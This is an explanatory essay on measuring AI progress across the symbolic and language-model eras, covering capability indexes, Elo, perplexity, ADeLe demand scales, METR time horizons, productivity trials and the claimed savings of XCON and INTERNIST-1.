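The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*. If programs from 1980 took only 1980 tests and models from 2026 took only 2026 tests, we could add 10 to the capability of every old program and the difficulty of every old test without changing any predicted score, because (*C* + 10) − (*D* + 10) = *C* − *D*.

For example, if an old program scores 73% on an old test and a new model scores 73% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1, each system's ability is one unit above its test's difficulty. The systems are equally capable if the tests are equally difficult, but the new model is 20 units ahead if its test is 20 units harder. The scores fit both cases equally well, and they would also fit a case in which the old program is ahead.

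The size of a unit is also undetermined, because halving every capability and difficulty in the old group and doubling every slope there leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues remove both kinds of freedom by fixing WinoGrande's values, but this works only if a chain of shared results connects every system to WinoGrande. With two unconnected groups, the fitting procedure would still produce a number for the gap between them, but that number would come from the procedure's bias toward small values, not from evidence about the programs.

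A link between the groups also has to produce an informative score. If a current model takes a 1980 test with a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts its ability 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and a score of 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. A perfect score sets no upper limit on its ability. Scores of zero are also uninformative. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

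Joining the eras would therefore take a long chain of intermediate systems, each with middling scores on both older and newer tests. The oldest benchmark in Ho and colleagues' data dates from 2016, and only a handful of their models date from before 2023, so their main analysis starts in that year. When they added the earlier results, the estimated yearly gain of the leading models fell from 0.55 units to 0.42. If a few more years of sparse data can change the rate by about a quarter, an extension to the 1970s would be much less reliable.

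### What could connect the eras?

One possible link is a reference system such as Prover9, an old theorem prover that is still run in new contests. LAMA plays a similar role in planning, and the re-created ELIZA plays a roughly similar one in conversation. A reference system is a fairly strong link within its own subject, but it scores zero on everything else. Ho and colleagues leave out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, a rule that would exclude most symbolic programs.

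Games provide a longer chain. The rules of chess stay the same, the opponents get stronger as programs improve, and chess programs have played in rated tournaments against people since 1967. If we ignore draws, the Elo rating system gives player A's chance of beating player B as

1/(1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

where *R* is a player's rating. This is the logistic curve again, with an opponent in place of a benchmark, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A series of overlapping opponents can link a program from the 1960s to one from 2026 without either playing the other. The result is probably the best scale that covers both eras, and it even allows claims about ratios, as long as they concern the odds of winning at chess.

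Chess ability is a poor guide to other abilities. On the chess puzzles in its index, Epoch AI reports scores of 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21% for an Anthropic model released two weeks earlier, though both models have the same overall index score, 156. A good chess program from the 1990s would probably beat both models on the puzzles, although it could do nothing else.

People have taken tests in both eras and can attempt almost any task, so they provide the broadest link. Human prescribers were judged beside MYCIN, human translators beside the programs of the 1960s, and professional transcribers beside the speech recognisers of 2016. But people are an imprecise reference, as the dispute over the human error rate on telephone conversations showed. Human abilities also correlate differently from those of programs. A person who plays chess at master level can read a newspaper, which chess programs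 never could. Lewis expects a single score would summarise the results much less well if people took AI benchmarks, or if AI models took IQ tests.

These links could support a comparison in theorem proving, chess or perhaps diagnosis. None is both broad and precise enough to measure how far apart a symbolic program and a language model are on a general scale.

### The case for the index

The index has advantages within the recent period. Epoch AI stresses that it is very cheap, because it reuses existing results instead of requiring new tests or user votes. It also covers a longer period than any one benchmark, since new benchmarks can replace saturated ones. Its rankings broadly match people's experience of using the models.

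The main trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and got a median gain of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set. They also checked whether companies had trained their models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. Models scored 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others of similar age. This difference equals about a fifth of a year's gain and could easily be due to chance.

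On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 (about 1.0 units compared with 0.6), even though many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel smaller, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable. Lewis's objections also raise the possibility that the index can't show which step was larger.

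### Are the intervals real?

The logistic curve determines how large each gain appears. With a slope of 1, a rise from 45% to 55% counts as 0.4 units, and a rise from 88% to 98% counts as 1.9. If capability and score instead followed a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, the two gains would be equal. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and found that the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%, so there is hardly any reason to prefer one based on fit.

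Lewis accepts that the choice of curve mostly affects small differences and that the broad trend would look similar with another one. But that similarity is weak evidence that the intervals between scores are meaningful. The index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, which doesn't measure the size of an improvement. If a company released a large upgrade in a hundred small steps instead of all at once, the highest rank would rise by a hundred instead of one.

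A stricter version of the formula gives every benchmark the same slope. One unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every benchmark, so the intervals would have a definite meaning. Researchers would have to choose benchmarks very carefully to make this true. Even then, as Lewis points out, the scale would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and nobody knows how that relates to general ability.

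Lewis's more serious objection is that researchers design benchmarks around current models. Suppose real progress slows, but new benchmarks cover narrower ranges of difficulty, so a small improvement produces a large rise in score. The formula can correct for this by estimating steeper slopes, but only if scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape, and real scores do so only roughly.

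The apparent acceleration in AI progress may come partly from the tests used to measure it. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' yearly gain rose from 0.35 units to 0.69 around April 2024. Later that year, companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At about the same time, researchers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the tasks those models do best. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The statistical method used to detect the acceleration also reported one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

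The problem is much worse between the two eras. The blocks world suited the vision programs of the 1960s, and Harpy's builders gave it a grammar it could search. Even if researchers found a few links between those tests and today's, they would be joining two sets of benchmarks designed around very different programs.

Lewis also questions whether one axis is enough. One axis works fairly well for language models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. But Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If researchers add many difficult programming tests to the index, models that are good at programming will rise on it without having changed.

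Symbolic programs violate this assumption. LAMA matched GPT-5 at planning but would score zero on almost every other benchmark, so any value of *C* would badly mispredict some of its scores.

The history of thermometers offers some hope for a better scale. Early thermometers disagreed slightly because mercury and alcohol expand differently. Physicists later developed a theory of heat that defined temperature independently of any liquid. Lewis thinks AI research could follow a similar path but doesn't expect it to soon. For now, an index is good evidence about which models are better and much weaker evidence about how much better they are.

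### What laboratories reported in late 2026

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the method, the company combines public benchmarks with internal ones. In December 2026, Kaplan used the results to respond to OpenAI's proposal for a different common measure.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by perplexity, the measure that speech researchers used for the difficulty of a task. Here it measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Companies usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

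OpenAI published this figure for 13 models that it has trained since GPT-3.5, tested on text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, or seven times as fast. Epoch AI's index also sped up, but only to about one and a half times its earlier rate. It rose about 11 points a year from GPT-4 to an OpenAI model of December 2025, which scores 157, and then about 16 points over roughly the next year, to a best score of 173. The index covers every company and the loss figures cover only OpenAI, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

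Sometimes the two kinds of measure don't even agree about which model is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, meaning it is the best at predicting text, but it scores well below o1 and o3 on the index. Kaplan explains that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

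Anthropic's index agrees closely with the earlier one from Ho and colleagues. On Anthropic's scale, GPT-4.5 is 45% of the way from GPT-4o to o3, and o1 is 70% of the way. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the figures are 43% and 69%. The intervals between models therefore don't seem to depend much on who chooses the benchmarks. But both indexes use the same curve and probably share many tests, so their agreement doesn't answer Lewis's objections.

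A loss figure is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.75. According to oaoage, each company also measures the loss on its own code, so only the trends can be compared.

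Perplexity can't cover the symbolic era either. MYCIN and LAMA don't assign probabilities to text, so they have no perplexity, and Harpy's perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because its grammar ruled out most sentences.

Outsiders can't easily check the companies' figures. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent testing of the abilities that matter most in AI research is also becoming harder.

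### Rating the tasks instead of the systems

ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, is a framework by Lexin Zhou and colleagues that gives each system several scores instead of one. It rates every question on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. The scale starts at 0 and has written descriptions up to level 5. For most kinds of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to primary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. For spatial and physical reasoning, copying a text is level 0, and predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3.

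A language model used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and people checked a sample of its ratings. A system's ability on one dimension is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand no more on any other dimension. The resulting profile might show that a model handles graduate-level physics but only simple spatial problems.

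ADeLe avoids the overlap problem, at least in principle. On Epoch AI's index, a benchmark's difficulty depends on how other systems performed on it. ADeLe bases difficulty on a written description instead, so a system's scores stay the same when other systems join the comparison. Someone could rate the difficulty of MYCIN's ten meningitis cases, or of the olympiad problems that Wu's method solved, even if no language model had attempted them.

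ADeLe profiles exist for 21 language models. The best of them have passed level 5 on every dimension, and their levels have risen at a roughly steady rate. Researchers also rated 183 questions from an international school test, which let them place pupils on some of the same scales. In 2023 and 2024, language models overtook strong pupils aged 13 to 14 on those scales.

Most of the scales are ordinal, however. The step from middle-school to high-school knowledge may not equal the step from high school to university, so a straight line on the graph doesn't show that progress was steady. One exception is the volume scale, on which each level usually represents ten times as much human working time as the level below. The highest scores are also uncertain, because no question is rated above 5.

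Symbolic programs would be hard to place on these scales because most of them can't read the questions. LAMA would fail every logic problem written in English and get the lowest score for reasoning because of a weakness in language. ADeLe already has a mild form of this problem with language models. If a question needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 biology, a model that knows the mathematics but not the biology gets it wrong, and the failure lowers its mathematics score. People could translate the questions into a formal language for LAMA, as doctors did with the cases for DXplain, but they would be doing part of the task.

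The method also assumes that a system succeeds less often as the level rises. MYCIN might give good advice about meningitis, which requires graduate-level knowledge, but fail a primary-school question about frogs. Its success depends on the subject and hardly at all on the level, so there is no meaningful level at which it answers half the questions correctly. A scale for bacterial infections alone would suit MYCIN much better, just as a scale for geometry problems that can be written as polynomial equations would suit Wu's method. Researchers could probably place most of the old programs on narrow scales like these, but they would need a separate scale for almost every program.

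## Can progress be stated as human time matched or saved?

Human working time seems usable as a unit for both eras, because researchers can time people at almost any job, including the MYCIN and LAMA tasks. Two measures based on it are easy to confuse. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Time saved is how much less time people take with a tool than they would have taken without it.

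A program with a long time horizon doesn't necessarily save its user time. Suppose a program has a horizon of four hours, meaning that it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Its user has to explain each task, check the result, and do the work by hand if the program has failed. If explaining and checking take one hour, the average task takes three hours (1 + ½ × 4) instead of four. If they take two and a half hours, the average task takes four and a half, which is longer than doing it without the program.

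### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known version of the measure. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from questions a programmer answers in seconds to work that would take about 30 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can usually check the answer.

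METR first pays experienced professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task counts as one hour long, because the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120 is 60. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically try each task. METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

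The AI system then gets the same instructions and attempts each task six times. Finally, a computer fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula behind the capability index, with log *h* as the system's capability and log *t* as the task's difficulty. But the difficulty comes from timing people, so the result is in hours and minutes instead of arbitrary units.

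If *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). A system with a one-hour horizon would then have these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 20% |
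| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 2% |

The horizon at any other success rate *p* is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), according to METR (2026). For 80% success, the one-hour system has a horizon of 15 minutes if β is 1 and 30 minutes if β is 2. A user who needs reliable work can therefore use the system only for tasks much shorter than one hour.

The curve describes the whole set of tasks, and a 50% success rate rarely means that a model has an even chance on each one. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, when the model had a horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third.

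The horizon measures how much human labour a system can replace (METR, 2026), not how long the system can work alone. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people do.

### The figures and their uncertainty

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models of their time, which Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives in round numbers for all but the last two:

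| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

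The newest figures are the least certain. Fitting the curve requires some tasks that a model usually fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. Its horizon could plausibly be from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours, the figure at the time, to 8 or 20. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

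Longer tasks would help, but METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few good programmers can take a month off to be timed. Only five of the 31 tasks in METR's set that take eight hours or more had valid timings from people. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, therefore doesn't take the figure for Opus 4.6 literally, although that figure had already made her forecasts for the year look too conservative.

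Changing the tasks also changes the results. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected or removed some old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so progress looked faster on the new set.

The human timings are also a source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. They would presumably have needed longer, so the recorded task lengths are too short. Accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by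 a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in each case, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the trend. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR assigned its stronger testers to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

The length of a "two-hour task" also depends on who does it. METR's testers are skilled but new to the project, like freelance contractors on their first day. METR's staff completed tasks from maintaining its own code about ten times as fast as outsiders did. A ten-hour horizon based on contractors' times might therefore correspond to about one hour of work by someone who knows the code.

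### Tidy tasks and office work

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report on the results. Horizons on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially. But when models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too, since METR rated the newest designs borderline and those of a year earlier clearly below its standard.

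The gap also appears inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with OpenAI and Google reports on tasks their own employees gave to AI. For 80% success, the extrapolated horizon of the best models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes).

This comparison is weakened by the 26.7-hour figure, which METR did not measure. Naam's article derives it from scores on Epoch AI's index. The high success rate required also affects the comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If they managed 80% only on 12-minute tasks, requiring 80% success instead of about half shortens the horizon more than tenfold. Some of the failures may also be tasks that nobody could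 have completed as described. Even so, the difference is much too large for these objections to explain entirely, and METR's horizons should not be read as the length of job one can hand to a model at work.

### The horizon of a calculator

The mathematician William Shanks spent many years in the 19th century calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimal places, of which the first 527 were right. In 1949 the electronic computer ENIAC calculated more than 2,000 places in about 70 hours. On a test made up of long calculations like this, ENIAC would have had a time horizon of many years, far longer than that of Claude Opus 4.6.

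A METR rule excludes some of the easier ways of getting such a result. It counts a thousand separate one-hour sums as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. But much of Shanks's work could not be divided like that, since each line depended on the one before.

Logic solvers have the same advantage. A SAT solver that works out a million simple consequences a second would make 900 million of these steps in 15 minutes. A person doing one step every second, day and night, would need about 28 years. Nobody will time a person doing this, so the human time would have to be a guess, and it could be too high because a person might find a shortcut.

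The people being timed might also use computers. METR gives its human testers the same tools as the AI systems, which is fair, but it makes the length of a task depend on when people do it. Calculating 700 digits of pi took Shanks years and takes someone with a modern laptop about a minute. The more useful an old program is, the more likely people now have it or something better, and the less time they need for the tasks it does. The same program could therefore have a horizon of years if researchers time people from its own day, but only minutes if they time people today.

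The choice of tasks can have an even larger effect. Suppose a hypothetical solver can do every constraint puzzle, however long, but nothing else. Researchers test it on puzzles and ordinary office jobs, mixed in the same proportions at every task length from one minute to 1,000 hours.

| Share of puzzles in the test | Solver's success at every length | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | Less than one minute |
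| 50% | 50% | Any value fits equally well |
| 60% | 60% | More than 1,000 hours |

The solver is the same in the first row and the last. Its success depends on the kind of task, not its length, so the curve is flat (β = 0) and a small change in the mixture of tasks moves the 50% crossing from one end of the test to the other. Nguyen and Fithian's definition of a horizon explicitly assumes that success falls as tasks get longer. If the puzzles were concentrated among the longest tasks, the solver's success would rise with length, and the formula would not give a meaningful horizon.

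An expert system's time horizon also depends on the test. DXplain was right on well over half of the cases doctors prepared for it when it had laboratory results. If a specialist would have needed an hour for each case, DXplain has a horizon of over an hour on a test of such cases, but it would fail all of METR's software tasks.

Human time works better for language models because their failures follow it fairly closely. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 AI systems on METR's tasks and found that human time predicted well how hard a task was for them. This finding covers one family of systems on one set of tasks, and it doesn't hold for a calculator. Human time also needs care as a measure for language models, since METR found similar growth in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

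A time horizon can therefore compare a symbolic program with a language model only within a narrow field where both attempt the same range of tasks and succeed less often as the tasks get longer. Planning problems might qualify, but researchers would need to time people solving them on paper, including problems such as rearranging 477 blocks.

### Does a doubled horizon mean doubled capability?

Even among language models, the human time matched could grow exponentially without ability doing so, because the time people need may rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An adult with no training might need weeks with the textbooks to answer a mathematics exam question that a doctoral student finishes in an hour, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times as good at the subject.

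Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time people take:

*t* = 2^*d*

where *t* is in minutes and *d* is the difficulty. A task of difficulty 3 takes eight minutes, one of difficulty 6 takes about an hour, and one of difficulty 9 takes eight and a half hours. An AI system that improves by one step every four months will double its horizon every four months. Its progress is perfectly steady on the scale of difficulty and exponential on the scale of time.

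METR's results are consistent with this. Among the models it has tested, solving an extra 6% of the tasks goes with about a doubling of the time horizon. People's times on the same task also tend to differ by multiples, as one would expect if ability divides the time instead of subtracting from it.

Capability is better measured on the scale of difficulty, in doublings of the horizon, than in minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, an increase of 426 minutes. That increase is larger than the whole horizon of Opus 4.5, so if minutes measured capability, this one upgrade, which took Anthropic about two and a half months, would be a bigger advance than everything in AI research up to November 2025. In doublings, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is 1.3, and the step from GPT-4's four minutes to Opus 4.5 is 6.2.

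The uncertainty in the newest figure weakens the example, because at the low end of its range Opus 4.6 is hardly ahead of Opus 4.5. But the same thing happens in a less extreme case. On METR's older set of tasks, Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes and Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, so that upgrade too would count for more than all earlier progress.

Employers pay for time, so minutes may be a better scale than difficulty for someone who wants to know how much paid work AI could do. At $50 an hour, a 293-minute task costs $244 of human labour and a 719-minute task costs $599. If a system that could do only the first task can now do both, the value of the largest job it can take over has more than doubled, regardless of how much its abilities have improved.

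The reply is only partly convincing. A system's value depends on how many jobs of each length exist, how often the system fails, and how long people spend checking its work, and the horizon includes none of these. The reply also defends a claim about labour, while many people read METR's chart as a claim about ability. Time is a ratio scale, so we can say that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is about two and a half times as long as Opus 4.5's, but this doesn't mean the model is two and a half times as capable.

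We also can't treat every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems and compared that with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth around 2024 may have come from models crossing this range.

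The data don't establish the shape of the growth either. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that exponential growth at a steady rate and growth at a rising rate now fit equally well. The horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 if the rate stays steady, but could do so in 2028 if it keeps rising.

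### The developer trial

Time saved is closer to what users care about than time matched, but it is harder to observe. A programmer who finishes a job with an AI tool knows how long it took, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without the tool, because the programmer won't do the same job twice. Every estimate of time saved therefore depends on how researchers estimate this unobserved time, called the counterfactual.

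The most reliable way to measure time saved is to decide at random when people may use the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes a trial of this kind that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the choice was random, the tasks done without AI show how long the others would probably have taken without it.

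The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

At about the same time, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, meaning that it could do half of the one-hour tasks in METR's set. It still slowed these programmers down. The results are compatible because the programmers knew their own code well and worked quickly without help, while the model lacked their knowledge of the project. The model's work also had to meet the project's standards, and the programmers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. They spent time reading the suggestions they rejected, and a test checked by a program does not count that time.

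The first trial had only sixteen programmers, and people who knew their code less well might have gained from the same tools. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, included newer tools and more programmers. Those who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

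METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. By then, some programmers would not take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. The value of a popular tool can therefore be harder to measure, because some people refuse to work without it.

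METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses another design, in which everyone does the same task. Participants had eight hours to make a program that trains an AI model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants cannot hold back tasks, and nobody has to work without AI. But the study covers only one task, and because it compares two AI models, it does not measure how much time either saves over working by hand.

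### What 637 scientists reported

Surveys are far cheaper than trials and can cover many more people. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), by Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half used it every day.

If the scientists worked 40 hours a week, saving seven hours means they did 47 hours of work in 15% less time, approximately. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect on their own work by 39 percentage points, on tasks they had just finished. An error half that size would erase the scientists' saving. The scientists may well be right, since science differs from programming and the tools had improved a great deal in a year and a half. But their answers alone can't establish the saving, and averaging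 637 guesses doesn't remove the error if most people err in the same direction.

Time spent checking is one likely source of error in estimates of time saved. A scientist may remember that a model summarised 20 papers in a minute but forget the hour spent finding a wrong number in the summary a month later. A colleague or reviewer may also find the mistake, and the scientist would not count their time.

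Reported time savings can also include work that people do only because the tool exists. Suppose a scientist spends two hours using AI to make an interactive map of some data, which would have taken 20 hours by hand. The scientist might report saving 18 hours. But if nobody would have made the map without AI, making it added two hours to the scientist's working week. The map may be worth much more than two hours of work, but that value isn't time saved.

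The survey offers slight evidence of this. About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the delay moves to later stages such as testing. If the laboratory was already busy, saving seven hours on producing ideas doesn't shorten the research by seven hours.

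### XCON

Companies also claimed savings in the symbolic era. The most famous claims were about XCON, a program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980. Digital sold computers as combinations of many parts. XCON used hand-written rules to check that an order was complete, add missing parts such as cables, and work out where everything should go. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, and the usual estimate was that it saved Digital $25 million a year. In *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989), Barker and O'Connor, who worked at the company, put the net return from XCON and its related programs at more than $40 million a year.

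These savings are in money, and most of them probably did not come from wages. Even if XCON had processed half of its 80,000 orders in a single year, $25 million would come to $625 an order, more than a technician would have earned for several hours' work. Much of the rest came from avoiding mistakes, because Digital had to send customers free parts when an order left something out. A figure for time saved would not include this benefit, and the scientists' seven hours might not include a similar one if AI also helps them avoid failed experiments.

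The $25 million estimate for XCON depends on what Digital would have done without it. That is as uncertain as it is for a modern tool, because Digital did not process a random half of its orders by hand for comparison. The company had already tried and failed to write conventional programs for the job, which makes it more plausible that it would have used technicians. But without XCON, Digital might have sold fewer combinations of parts, and so needed fewer technicians than the estimate assumes.

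The work of maintaining a system is easier to see. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had grown to more than 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year as Digital's products changed. People had to find and write those changes, much as doctors had to keep DXplain up to date. An estimate that counts only the technicians' time leaves out the programmers'. Scientists don't maintain the language models they use, but the companies that sell them do, and the survey doesn't count that work either.

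Total savings also depend on how many people use a program and how often. If Digital had sold twice as many computers, XCON would have saved about twice as much with the same rules. If twice as many scientists start using the same AI model, the hours saved across science may double. A much more capable program saves nothing if nobody uses it. Comparing XCON's $25 million with the scientists' seven hours a week would therefore mostly compare Digital's sales with the popularity of chatbots, rather than the programs' capabilities.

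Researchers could instead repeat METR's fixed-task design with programs from both eras. Participants would all configure the same orders and be randomly assigned to work by hand, with a program like XCON, or with a current language model. Comparing the groups' times, including time spent checking and correcting errors, would show how much time each program saved on that job. Each group would need training with its tool. The XCON-like program would also need up-to-date rules for the parts in the orders, and the hours spent writing those rules would be counted separately.

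## Can progress be stated in years?

Claims about AI also use "years" in several senses. A person-year is one person's work for one year, so a program that five people built in three years took 15 person-years. "Years of progress" means a gain in performance divided by an earlier yearly rate of improvement. If a field used to gain two percentage points a year, a program that gains ten represents five years of progress, even if one student wrote it in a month. Experts also estimate how much of the distance to human ability a field has covered in, say, 20 years, and use that to calculate how many years remain.

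### What INTERNIST-1 and Cyc cost

Builders of symbolic systems often reported their effort in person-years, because writing down knowledge was most of the work. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, reported that the knowledge base of their diagnostic program took 15 person-years to build. It held more than 500 disease profiles, each a list of findings with one number for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have it. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, the numbers for jaundice mean that about half of patients with the disease have jaundice, but that the disease is an unusual cause of it.

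Volunteers, mostly medical students and doctors, wrote the profiles, according to Miller's *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR)* (2010). A volunteer read 50 to 250 journal articles about a disease and listed only findings that at least two separate groups had reported. Each profile usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. At that pace, 500 profiles would take 20 to 40 person-years, more than the 15 reported in the 1982 paper. Either the early profiles went faster or the builders left out some of the volunteers' time. By 2010 the total had reached about 50 person-years, including upkeep.

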